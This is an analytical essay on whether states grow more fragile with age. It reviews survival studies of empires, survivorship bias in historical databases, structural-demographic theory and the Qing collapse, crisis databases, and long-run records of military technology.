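In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reports that their lifespans averaged about 220 years and fit a constant hazard. This means that an empire of any age had about a 0.45% chance of ending each year, and about a 40% chance of lasting another two centuries.

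Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used more data and found instead that the hazard rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then leveled off. Their data came from their own Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, which supplied 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and from Seshat, a databank of world history, which supplied 291 political units. They compared several possible shapes for the hazard using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and the rising-then-flat shape scored best.

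They also checked whether the pattern depended on which states they included and how they dated them. One of them, Luke Kemp, explained in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end because of a disputed succession, and that they used both early and late estimates of when each state began and ended. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the Americas, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

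The figures below, which are invented, show how the two findings differ.

| Age in years | Still standing if the hazard is always 0.4% | Still standing if the hazard rises evenly from 0 to 0.6% over 200 years, then stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 86% |
| 200 | 45% | 55% |
| 300 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 20% | 17% |

The gap is widest in a state's first century. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how many states ended young, which is very hard to know for ancient history.

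Stefano Ciliberti's study supports Arbesman. Using a list of 168 empires from the past five thousand years, he found an average lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. Under a constant hazard, the median would be 0.693 times the average, or 207 years, which is close to what he found. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant hazard (*p* = 0.71). The test was rather lenient because Ciliberti had fitted the hazard to the same data, and he notes that a high *p*-value does not prove the hypothesis.

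The two studies also counted different things. Ciliberti included only powers that ruled subordinate territories, and treated Rome and Byzantium as one empire. The five longest-lived entries on his list include Elam, in ancient Iran, and the Republic of Venice, neither of which is in MOROS.

### The missing short-lived states

The rise in hazard that Scheffer and colleagues found might come from gaps in the historical record. A state that lasted fifteen years may have left no inscriptions, coins or buildings, or historians may have classified it as a revolt. Suppose that 1,000 states all face a constant hazard of 0.5% a year. Historians know of 30% of those that ended in their first century, 80% of those that ended in their second, and all the rest. Among the states they know of, the hazard would appear to rise with age.

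| Century of the state's life | States that ended | Of these, known to historians | True chance of ending in that century | Chance calculated from known states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 393 | 118 | 39% | 17% |
| Second | 239 | 191 | 39% | 34% |
| Third | 145 | 145 | 39% | 39% |

A researcher with this incomplete list would conclude that the risk rises for two centuries and then levels off, although it never changed.

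In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024), the physicist Tobias Wand tested this possibility on the real data. He multiplied a constant-hazard curve by the chance that a state of age *t* appears in the record, which he set at 1 − exp(−λₚ*t*), with λₚ a positive constant. This chance is close to zero for very short-lived states and approaches one for old ones. For MOROS, the combined model fit almost exactly as well as the rising hazard, with an AIC difference of about 1.1. For Seshat, it fit slightly worse but still reasonably well. Wand wrote that he did not mean to refute the 2023 study, which had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented regions.

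There are good reasons to think that short-lived states are missing from the data. Seshat mostly records information at intervals of a century, so it can miss a state that rose and fell between two of those dates. Wand gives the example of the English Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years and which historians may count as a revolutionary period instead of a state. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that MOROS requires institutions that could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. A realm that broke up when its founder died might fail that test, and leaving it out would make young states look safer than they were. States may still become more fragile with age, but the statistics do not establish it.

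The studies agree much more about older states, whose hazard seems roughly flat after two centuries. If problems kept accumulating while technology stood still, the hazard should keep rising. A flat hazard could still hide some aging, because the weakest states end first. If half of all states had a constant hazard of 1% a year and half 0.2%, the average would start at 0.6% and fall to about 0.33% after 200 years, even though no state had become safer. A gradual rise in each state's own hazard could offset that fall and keep the average flat.

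### What counts as an end

Kemp defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that take resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. In MOROS, a state ends when its form, function or sovereignty changes significantly. Such changes include a complete breakdown of government and the economy, but also a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Political units are divided even more finely in Seshat, which lists eight in succession for the Kingdom of France between Charlemagne and Louis XIV, although none of the changes between them was a collapse.

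States also commonly end by conquest. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated the history of Old World states, and in that simulation growing neighbors annexed 70% of them, while the other 30% broke down from within. All of the largest simulated empires broke down from within, since they had few rivals strong enough to invade them. Nobody has yet sorted the historical states in MOROS this way. Kemp called separating genuine collapses from changes of elite one of the most useful next steps.

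MOROS omits some of the most famous collapses, including those of the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization, Minoan Crete and Easter Island. They are among thirty societies it excludes because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. Even for well-documented states, historians can disagree about the end date. The Byzantine Empire fell to the Ottomans in 1453, but crusaders had already sacked its capital and divided its territory in 1204. Using the earlier date shortens its life by 249 years, which is more than the median lifespan in Ciliberti's list.

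The two databases that Scheffer and colleagues used, Seshat and MOROS, are also not fully independent. Seshat was one of the main sources for MOROS, so they agree partly because MOROS copied some of its dates from Seshat.

### Explanations for aging

Scheffer and colleagues suggested four reasons why states might become more fragile: environmental damage, growing complexity (Tainter's explanation), rising inequality, and institutions that let an elite extract wealth from everyone else. They tested none of these, and in *The vulnerability of aging states* they described their result as "inviting a search for mechanisms". Technological stagnation was not among the four, although an advocate of that explanation could connect it to some of them, for example by arguing that better farming methods would have relieved worn-out soils.

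Archaeologists have separate evidence that societies can lose resilience. Kemp's BBC article describes the early farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before a major crisis. The Pueblo crises came in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average 195 years apart. This evidence does not depend on dating the end of a state, so it is a useful check on the survival statistics. But slower recovery could have several different causes.

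Kemp puts most weight on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers more than 400 societies over five thousand years, he argues that wealthy, status-seeking elites lead their societies into collapse, and that ordinary people often lived better afterward. *The People's History of Collapse*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports the book's claim that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. On this account, a slowdown would be dangerous mainly if it allowed a few people to take a larger share of resources.

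The survival data do not yet support that theory over its rivals, because MOROS had no information on the causes of each ending when Kemp described it in 2024. Like slow technology, high inequality was common to most premodern states, so it can't by itself explain why one fell after 80 years and another after 400. Kemp would need to show that more equal states lasted longer, or that inequality rose before states fell. Even a rise would be ambiguous, because a long peace gives the rich time to accumulate land, so older states might be more unequal whether or not inequality weakened them.

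In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) proposed how inequality could bring down a state that looked strong. Another version of their paper, *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (2018), explains the steps. In their basic model, every faction in a state receives the same income each round and decides whether to cooperate or rebel. Cooperating factions pool their income and divide it according to power. Rebels stay out of the pool and incur a penalty, but they gain power for later rounds.

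While the factions cooperate, the strongest take a growing share of the pool and use it to become stronger still. Eventually the weakest does better by rebelling. One rebellion usually does little harm, but it leaves less for everyone else to share. If several other factions are already close to rebelling, the loss leads one of them to rebel, which shrinks the pool again and leads the next to do the same. The state falls apart soon after its leader's power peaks. Rebellion then spreads power more evenly until cooperation is worthwhile again, and the cycle restarts.

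Lawson and Oak had no suitable data to fit, so they checked whether the cycle persisted when they changed the assumptions. It persisted under small random shocks but not large ones. Their historical examples include Caesar's civil war, which followed his conquest of Gaul, and King John of England's concessions to his nobles after Richard I's foreign wars. Such cases are easy to find, and a proper test would also count the powerful rulers whose states stayed intact. Ciliberti's data offer some indirect support. He measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and found that the average empire was about as large at its end as it had been over its lifetime. Empires that lasted less than three centuries showed no typical period of shrinking. A sudden revolt would produce that pattern, but so would a sudden invasion.

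Incomes never grow in the basic model, yet the state still goes through long stable periods. It breaks down because power becomes concentrated. The model cannot show whether growth would have postponed the revolt, as Thiel's account of politics would suggest.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, tried to measure the burden of administration instead. Their equation is

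d*x*/d*t* = *r* × *x* × (1 − exp(α*t*))

where *x* is an empire's territory, *r* its natural rate of expansion, α the growth rate of the burden, and *t* the number of years before or after the empire's peak. Before the peak *t* is negative, so the term in brackets is positive and the empire expands. Afterward the term turns negative and the empire shrinks ever faster in proportion to its size. The equation fit the territory of fourteen empires well, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany.

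This is weaker evidence for aging than it looks. All fourteen had already lost most of their territory, and the equation can only produce a rise and a fall. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt changes from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping. One of their examples was Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did become independent in 1822. As evidence of a growing burden, they cite Britain's Colonial Service, which expanded from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. About 7,000 of those posts were added after 1947, the year India became independent, so the empire was already breaking up during much of the expansion.

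### Technology is missing from the data

To test the stagnation argument directly, a researcher would need to know how fast technology was changing in each state and period. Suppose that *z* is 1 in periods of stagnation and 0 in periods of progress. A standard survival model would then be

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β*z*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard at age *t* when technology is advancing. If β came out at 0.7, stagnation would double the hazard, and if it came out at zero, stagnation would make no difference. None of these survival studies estimates such a number. They rely on dates, to which Ciliberti added a measure of size, and MOROS as Kemp describes it has no measure of technology.

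Seshat comes closest to having the data such a test needs. Researchers have used its records to study what drove changes in military technology, and have linked the horse bit and bridle to the rise of the first large empires. But its observations are mostly a century apart, so a state that lasted 200 years would contribute only two or three, too few to establish whether its technology stalled before its troubles began. The bridle example also complicates the case against a slowdown, because new empires usually grow by absorbing their neighbors, so an advance in cavalry probably shortened the lives of many states.

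The data also include no fast-growing societies to compare with the slow ones, because the states that Scheffer and colleagues studied all predate 1800, before sustained growth was normal anywhere. Adding modern states would help only a little. Most of them are young and still standing, so we know only how long they have lasted so far, and they also differ from ancient kingdoms in medicine, weapons and relations with other states.

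The average lifespans that Arbesman and Ciliberti found imply that a state had a 0.34% to 0.45% chance of ending each year. If stagnation had caused all of those endings, and modern states were as fragile as ancient empires, a given state would have a 0.7% to 0.9% risk of ending during two years of complete stagnation, and a 10% to 13% risk over thirty years. This rough estimate probably overstates the danger, because conquest and disputed successions ended many states, and many of the endings were not collapses. It could still be too low if Thiel is right that modern democracies depend on growth.

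## Databases of crises and state breakdown

Knowing when states ended doesn't explain why they ended. The most developed account of the causes is structural-demographic theory, which attributes instability to falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions and a weakening state treasury. Some of its supporters have also built a database of 168 historical crises and recorded what followed each one. Their work is relevant to the last two steps of the argument against a slowdown, that slow growth leads to conflict and that conflict leads to the end of the state.

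### From Goldstone to Turchin

Later research on state breakdown builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), which studied England, France, Turkey and China between 1600 and 1850. The breakdowns came in two waves, one in the middle of the seventeenth century and another from the late eighteenth. Population had grown for generations before each wave, but barely grew in most of Europe during the calmer period between them. Goldstone argued that a growing population strains a farming society at every level, from the villages to the treasury.

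Peter Turchin, who began as an ecologist studying animal populations, turned this into mathematical models in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He coined the word "cliodynamics" for the study of history through models tested against data. He and the historian Sergey Nefedov later described "secular cycles", in which agrarian states pass from growth to crisis and back over two to three centuries.

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a cycle runs. A new regime restores order and expands its territory, and the population grows. After some generations the good land runs out, but the population keeps growing. Output per person falls, food prices rise and wages buy less. Landowners and employers profit from cheap labor, so more families can afford to prepare a son for high office. The number of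 offices hardly changes, so more of these sons fail to get one. Meanwhile the government needs more money for soldiers and officials, and both the rich and the poor resist paying it.

According to this theory, misery alone seldom causes a revolution. It usually also takes frustrated members of the elite to lead the poor, and a government without the money to buy off or defeat them. Under these conditions, a famine or a lost war may set off a revolt that the same state would have survived a century earlier. Such triggers are considered largely unpredictable, and the theory's measures are meant to capture only the pressure that builds up beforehand.

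### The political stress index

Goldstone and Turchin measured that pressure with a political stress index, which multiplies three terms:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) represents ordinary people's readiness to join a revolt. Researchers usually calculate it from the inverse of real wages or, in farming societies, the inverse of land per person. For modern countries, Turchin also includes the shares of the population living in cities and in their twenties. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises when more people compete for each elite position. Researchers have estimated it from university enrollments, numbers of millionaires and pass rates in civil-service examinations. State fiscal distress (SFD) rises with deficits or debt and, in some versions, with distrust of the government.

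The figures below are invented. Each row keeps the changes of the row above it.

| Situation | MMP | EMP | SFD | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real wages fall by a third | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Candidates per office double | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fiscal distress doubles | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Multiplying the terms expresses the claim that the pressures amplify one another. Doubling fiscal distress would add only 1 to the index at the starting point, but it adds 3 in the last row. For the same reason, relieving any one pressure lowers the index considerably. If the government in the last row creates enough offices to bring EMP back to 1, the index falls by half, even if wages and the budget don't improve.

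### Where technology enters

A technological slowdown would affect this index mainly through wages. If it left wages 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, MMP and the whole index would both be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as high. That adds 0.11 to the index in the first row of the table and 0.67 in the last. By this theory, a slowdown does little harm to a country with sound finances and few frustrated elites, and much more to one already close to breakdown. Slower growth could also raise the other two terms by reducing tax revenue and the supply of well-paid posts.

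But faster technological progress does not reliably lower the index. Population growth can absorb the gain. If new techniques raise total output by 1% a year while the population grows by 1.2%, output per person is about 9% lower after fifty years. The gain can also go to people who are already rich. If an invention raises output per worker from 100 units to 120 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, workers still earn 60 units and MMP does not change. The owners' income rises from 40 units to 60, and more of their children can compete for the same offices, which makes the society less stable by the theory's measure even though it is richer.

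Thiel's "loser for every winner" therefore has a counterpart here, but it concerns elite positions more than income. A country's economy can grow quickly while the number of senators, judges and top officials stays fixed.

### The breakdown of Qing China

The Qing dynasty ruled China from 1644 until the revolution of 1911–12. More than 20 million people died in the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the worst of the rebellions against the dynasty. Orlandi and colleagues tested the theory's explanation of the dynasty's fall against rival explanations based on drought, famine or foreign war.

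Farming technology had improved before the trouble began. Maize and sweet potatoes had reached China under the previous dynasty, farmers adopted better methods, and the population grew from 125 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850. Total output would have had to grow by almost 0.8% a year over that period to keep output per person constant. In the eighteenth century it grew more slowly than the population, so output per person fell from a peak around 1700. Between 1766 and 1812 the population rose by 75%, but farmland by only about 1%. The average height of Chinese laborers also fell in the nineteenth century, from 164 centimeters to less than 162.

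Competition for office also became harsher. The metropolitan examination, which led to the highest degree, had 2,500 candidates in 1691, of whom 6.2% passed. In 1850 it had 6,000, of whom 3.5% passed. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, had failed the civil-service examinations four times, and most of his senior commanders had also failed them. The government worsened the competition by selling degrees to raise money. It sold more than 315,000 between 1820 and 1850, creating a crowd of degree-holders for whom it had no posts. The budget stayed in surplus until about 1840. Suppressing the rebellion then cost more than 290 million taels of silver, and later wars and indemnities added hundreds of millions more.

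For the Qing, Orlandi and colleagues calculated the index roughly as

PSI = (*N*/*L*) × (*N*/*J*) × (*D*/*R*)

where *N* is the population, *L* the area of farmland, *J* the number of top degrees awarded each year, *D* the budget deficit and *R* the state's revenue. They compared it with the amount of internal war in each of 28 decades, counting a year twice if two rebellions were under way. The index accounted for about half of the variation between decades, and it predicted best when they used its value from ten years earlier. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal war. Some bad droughts had struck in the eighteenth century, when public granaries still worked, and no great revolt followed.

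This is one of the better tests of the theory, but the formula has weaknesses. Population appears in it twice, so doubling the population quadruples the index if farmland, degrees and the budget ratio stay the same. The index may therefore reflect little more than population growth followed by a deficit in China. The formula doesn't include the size of the elite, because no reliable count exists. It also omits crop yields, so a field counts the same even if a better technique lets it feed twice as many people. Orlandi and colleagues report that real wages, which would reflect better yields, gave much the same result.

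Much of the deficit in the fiscal term paid for fighting rebels, so part of the index rose because of the wars it was supposed to predict. The ten-year lead reduces this problem but does not remove it, because rebellions lasted for years and the researchers filled gaps in the data with a smoothing method that uses later values as well as earlier ones. Unless the fiscal term is shifted to stay positive, *D* is negative in years of surplus, and greater hardship then lowers the index. Some of the dates are uncertain too. Farmland per person fell from 7.87 to 2.78 *mu* (a *mu* is about 614 square meters), but the paper's text places this fall between 1736 and 1851, while its table places it between 1600 and 1887.

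Even on the published figures, the index fits the rebellions better than the fall of the dynasty. It peaked in the 1840s, and the Qing survived for another sixty years. By the end of the century, the wars had reduced the population and the government had added posts, so the pressure had eased somewhat. Orlandi and colleagues attribute the final collapse partly to foreign powers, whose victories deprived the state of money, territory and respect. Those powers had industrial weapons, and China had few. Tainter saw this danger for a society that slows down while its rivals do not, which is different from the claim that stagnation causes conflict within a society.

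### What followed 168 crises

Most writing about crises concentrates on a few famous ones, such as the fall of Rome and the French Revolution. To get a broader sample, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), an extension of Seshat. They define a crisis as a period of "high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction", in which unrest or institutional failure appears to be growing compared with the previous fifty years or so. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of the preprint, they collected about 250 cases from historians and the published literature, dating from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, and 168 had enough data to use. The list includes near misses as well as disasters.

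Researchers mark each possible outcome of a crisis as present, absent or unknown. Seshat's entry for Cahokia, a large Native American town near present-day St. Louis, lists decline and collapse as present between 1200 and 1250, civil war and uprising as absent, and epidemic and revolution as unknown. A severity score counts how many of fifteen outcomes occurred. If an unknown outcome adds nothing to the score, poorly documented crises will look milder than they were.

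According to FJehn, about half of the crises involved a civil war and only about 5% a collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted a year or less and others more than two centuries. Hoyer and colleagues found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another, so a crisis that brought an epidemic, for example, was no more or less likely to bring a revolution. They concluded that there is no "typical" crisis. In the preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) added that a society's size, religion, administration and era did little to predict what would happen to it.

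The 5% figure matters for the last step of the argument against a slowdown. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of entering such a crisis in the next thirty years, and stagnation would double it. At the historical rates, its risk of collapse would rise from 0.5% to 1%, and its risk of civil war from 5% to 10%. The 10% and the doubling are only illustrations, but they show that civil war would be the more realistic fear. Historians are also more likely to remember a crisis that destroyed a society than one that passed with little damage, so the true share of crises that end in collapse may be lower than 5%.

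CrisisDB cannot show whether stagnation causes crises, because it leaves out long periods when technology stagnated without a serious crisis. It does allow a rough comparison between eras of slow and fast technological change. FJehn reports that crises were no milder around 1850 than around 1000 BC, and that those of the past thousand years were, if anything, slightly worse. By 1850, railways and steam engines were spreading through Europe and North America. If technical progress protects societies from severe crises, the effect is either too small to appear in these data or began after the period they cover.

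The same shock could also lead to opposite results. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in both England and Egypt. In England, wealth became more evenly spread and workers gained rights, while Egypt's rulers mostly responded with repression. Such pairs suggest that much depends on how the powerful react, and neither the political stress index nor any measure of technology measures that reaction.

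### Crises that ended in reform

A second team led by Daniel Hoyer looked more closely at the reactions in four CrisisDB cases where pressure rose and violence began, but no civil war or revolution followed at the time (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, *Crises Averted*, 2025).

| Case | Main reforms | Sources of new wealth or relief | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494–287 BC | Tribunes to represent commoners, debt relief, land for farmers | Conquered farmland | Political violence and civil wars from 133 BC |
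| England, 1819–1838 | Wider right to vote, labor laws, continued after 1838 | Industry, empire, emigration | No revolution |
| Russia, 1855–1881 | Abolition of serfdom, new courts and schools | Earlier conquests | Revolutions in 1905 and 1917 |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Income tax, union rights, pensions, unemployment insurance | Industry, earlier westward expansion | Several decades of low unrest |

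*When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, an institute involved in the research, reports that the reforms worked where enough of the elite accepted losses, the changes addressed more than one grievance, and the state could afford to sustain them. These conditions were weakest in Russia, where former serfs had to pay for their freedom, many nobles lost money, and revolutionaries killed the reforming emperor, Alexander II, in 1881. Hoyer and colleagues concede that the reforms arguably delayed Russia's crisis rather than averted it.

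Growth helped in all four countries, though only two owed much of it to new technology. Rome's territory nearly doubled during the period, and the government could give conquered land to poor citizens without taking it from rich ones. By the late second century BC the conquests had slowed. When the tribune Tiberius Gracchus tried to redistribute land in 133 BC, a group of senators murdered him, and a century of intermittent civil war followed. This is the closest match in the study to Thiel's account, in which politics turns nasty once there is no growth to share. But Rome grew at its neighbors' expense, and the end of its conquests is a poor proxy for a technological slowdown.

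In England and the United States, industry paid for the reforms and created much of the need for them. Workers had crowded into unhealthy cities and dangerous factories, and their anger drove the protests. Emigration relieved some of the discontent in England, as millions left for North America and Australia. But Ireland had even higher emigration and more political violence, and France and Spain had revolutions despite having colonies. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that wealth and emigration, without the reforms, cannot explain why England avoided revolution.

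In the American case, output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but political violence and polarization were lower during the Depression than in the 1890s, when the economy was industrializing fast. Workers' pay relative to output per person had been rising since early in the century, and the government responded to the slump with public works and social insurance. The case shows that a deep fall in income need not bring civil conflict. But Hoyer and colleagues picked it because it ended well, so it is not evidence that such falls are usually harmless.

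That method of selection limits the study, because testing whether reform prevents breakdown would also require looking at governments that reformed and fell anyway. Hoyer and colleagues did not calculate a full stress index for the four cases, and they acknowledge that the pressure may have been lower than in countries that broke down. They also sometimes interpret the reforms generously. They count England's Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to extend support to the poor, but it pushed many of them into workhouses and provoked a new wave of protest.

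England is also a difficult case for the theory. By Goldstone's own calculations, England's stress index was fairly high from the early nineteenth century until 1850, yet the country had strikes and riots but no revolution. Hoyer and colleagues respond that the theory was meant to explain why pressure builds, not what happens next. They compare crises to a ginkgo leaf, with a narrow stem of common causes and a wide spread of outcomes. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful as a warning. If high stress can lead to anything from a wider franchise to the Taiping Rebellion, then evidence that a slowdown raises stress is not enough to show that it endangers the state.

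### How well the theory has stood up to tests

Turchin's best-known forecast, published in *Nature* in February 2010, was that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive of political events. They found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had risen sharply after 2010 in the United States, Britain and several large western European countries, and concluded that the forecast was correct. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, point out that the people who made the forecast also judged it, and that one success cannot validate a whole research program.

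The forecast deserves some credit because Turchin published it in advance and named both the period and the direction of change. But unrest could have risen for reasons outside his theory, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Because a crisis like that hits many countries at once, their results are closer to one success than to half a dozen. Protest did increase as he predicted, but the state did not break down in any of these countries. The forecast also does not support the view that slow technological progress caused the unrest. Hoyer and colleagues date the American turn for the worse to the 1970s and 1980s, and link it to changes in economic policy that reversed workers' earlier gains.

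Critics have also questioned the data. In 2019 several of Seshat's founders reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wrongdoing, appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data points were missing, and that the team had treated these gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. The result reversed when they used only the observed data or filled the gaps with standard methods. *Nature* published the retraction in 2021. The episode does not discredit CrisisDB, which has a separate code for unknown outcomes, but it shows that the way researchers treat missing data can change a result, and gaps are common in records of ancient crises.

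Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed 127 works on cliodynamics published between 2003 and 2026. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of them. Of the 35 works mainly about structural-demographic theory, 16 applied it to a case and only two set out to test it. Most of the applications reported that the theory fitted, without saying what a poor fit would have looked like. Researchers rely on the Seshat databank less than critics sometimes suggest. Thirty-eight works engaged with it, but only 16 used it as a data source or designed tests around it, and researchers have calculated stress indices for Britain, Poland and France from national statistics. The review counts works by type and does not grade their quality, so a study classed as an application, like the one on the Qing, may still contain a serious statistical test.

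Evidence for secular cycles is mixed. FJehn argued that if states went through such cycles, those states should end in a major crisis, but in CrisisDB some survived huge crises and others ended after small ones. This argument is not decisive, because the theory allows a state to recover through reform. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, tested the simpler claim that years of political violence cluster more than chance would produce. They found clustering in records of Chinese wars since 221 BC and of deadly American riots since 1780. Clustering is weak or absent in European records, although those records are sparser and include nonviolent disturbances.

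Jochim and Bornholdt also showed that waves of upheaval can arise without an economic cause. In their model, 2,500 simulated people sit on a grid, and each may copy a neighbor's political opinion. Popular opinions spread more easily, nobody returns to an opinion they have dropped, and a new opinion appears at regular intervals. Long periods of agreement alternate with sudden takeovers by another opinion, even though the model contains no wages, population growth, taxes or technology. Recurring crises in the historical record are therefore weak evidence for structural-demographic theory, and even weaker evidence that stagnation causes them.

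The second test that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos identified is the more relevant to a slowdown today because it applied the theory to industrialized societies. It revealed conditions that limit the theory's use outside the agrarian societies for which Goldstone and Turchin developed it. In the Qing model, land is fixed and more food leads to more people. In rich countries today, few people farm and birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen, so population growth no longer cancels the gains from new techniques. The pressures that could still apply are income inequality, a surplus of ambitious graduates and public debt. Slower technological progress is only one of several things that could make them worse.

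## Did technology stall before states fell?

Researchers need a dated series of techniques or output to tell whether stagnation came before or after a breakdown, and very few such series begin before 1800. The main ones are lists of the weapons states used, measurements of pollution from ancient mines, counts of shipwrecks, and reconstructions of national income.

### Ten thousand years of weapons

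The longest series comes from Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021). *Rise of the war machines* tracks military technology because wars leave behind weapons, walls and written descriptions. For 373 societies in the Seshat databank, the researchers recorded whether each society had each of 46 items in six categories: metals, projectiles, handheld weapons, armor, transport animals and fortifications. An item counted only if a society used it on a significant scale, whether it had invented or copied the item. The researchers combined the items into one score and followed it century by century in 35 small areas of the world from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution.

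The score generally rose over the long run, although some areas lost technologies for a time. The researchers tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next. The strongest predictors were the area's existing technology, the size of the world's population, closeness to the Silk Routes, the arrival of ironworking and cavalry, and a language related to that of well-armed societies. The state's own population, territory and administration made no detectable difference. Arabia, for example, had no large empire in AD 300, but its people were adopting much of the equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia as their trade with Rome and Persia grew.

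The part played by world population comes from a model associated with the economist Michael Kremer:

d*T*/d*t* = *k* × *N* × *T*

Here *T* is the level of technology, *N* the number of people in the world and *k* a constant. Technology grows faster when there are more potential inventors and more existing techniques to build on. Dividing both sides by *T* gives a growth rate of *k* × *N*. If a state with a tenth of the world's people fell apart and a third of them died, *N* would fall by about 3%, and so would the growth rate of technology. In this model, the fall of one state barely affects worldwide invention.

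These results make it hard to blame a state's fall on its own failure to invent. States along the same trade routes came to share the same sets of weapons, so differences in weapons probably do not explain why one fell and another survived. But Turchin and colleagues studied what changes technology, not how technology affects states, and they did not include breakdowns among their predictors. Their result for population is also less secure than it looks, because world population has a single value in each century and the model cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that was growing worldwide.

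### What followed the long plateaus

A companion study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), tested 17 possible reasons why societies became larger and more complex, including irrigation, trade, class conflict and belief in punishing gods. It tested more than 100,000 combinations of them. The joint spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect, and other military technology and productive, long-established farming also helped. The remaining explanations had little or no support.

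The researchers also traced the size of the three largest societies in their sample from 3500 BC to AD 1500. The size increased during the third millennium BC, stagnated during the second, increased rapidly during the first and then fluctuated around the same level for about 1,500 years. The record therefore has two long plateaus after which to look for a decline.

The plateau of the second millennium BC ended around 1200 BC, when the Hittite Empire and several other states of the eastern Mediterranean fell. Their technology had not stalled before they fell. Chariots, composite bows, shields and helmets had spread over the preceding centuries, and Egypt had become the first state to control more than a million square kilometers.

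The later plateau ended when gunpowder allowed empires to grow still larger. Rome and many other empires fell during the plateau, but their falls hardly affect the curve because other large empires could replace them. The plateau is therefore better evidence of the limits on the size of empires than of the safety of any one empire.

The fitted model describes what happens to a society's size when technology stops changing. Its main equation can be written as

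*S*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + 1.2 × *S*ₜ − 0.04 × *S*ₜ²

where *S* combines population, territory and the size of the largest city on a scale on which each unit is a tenfold increase, and *t* counts centuries. The term *c* depends on farm yields, the age of farming, and iron and cavalry. For a society with iron, cavalry, yields of 1.5 tons per hectare and 5,000 years of farming behind it, *c* is 0.33 and *S* settles at about 6.3. If a disaster cut that society to a tenth of its size, it would be back to about 30% of its old size after two centuries and 54% after four. With technology frozen, the model predicts fluctuation and slow recovery instead of decline. However, a smooth curve of this kind leaves no room for a threshold beyond which a society cannot recover, so it could not have revealed one.

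Recoveries were common. Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, found that 23 of Seshat's areas took about 2,500 years on average to pass from low to high complexity. Unbroken political institutions lasted about 500 years on average in the middle part of that transition, so no area completed it under a single set of institutions. All of them went through crises in which complexity dropped sharply and later recovered. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers left out twelve areas that never reached high complexity, and any society that collapsed early and for good would be among those.

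Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, fitted a model with random shocks to data from 25 areas and also found a general drift toward larger and more complex societies. The shocks mattered more for small societies than for large ones, the opposite of what we would expect if complexity made societies fragile. But the agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of this research uses the same data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity drew on the Seshat database.

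### Roman lead and Roman ships

The record of Roman output is much better dated. Roman smelters released lead into the air when they extracted silver from lead ore. The wind carried some of it to Greenland, where snow buried it in yearly layers. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured the lead in one ice core more than 21,000 times and dated the ancient layers to within a year or two (*Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*).

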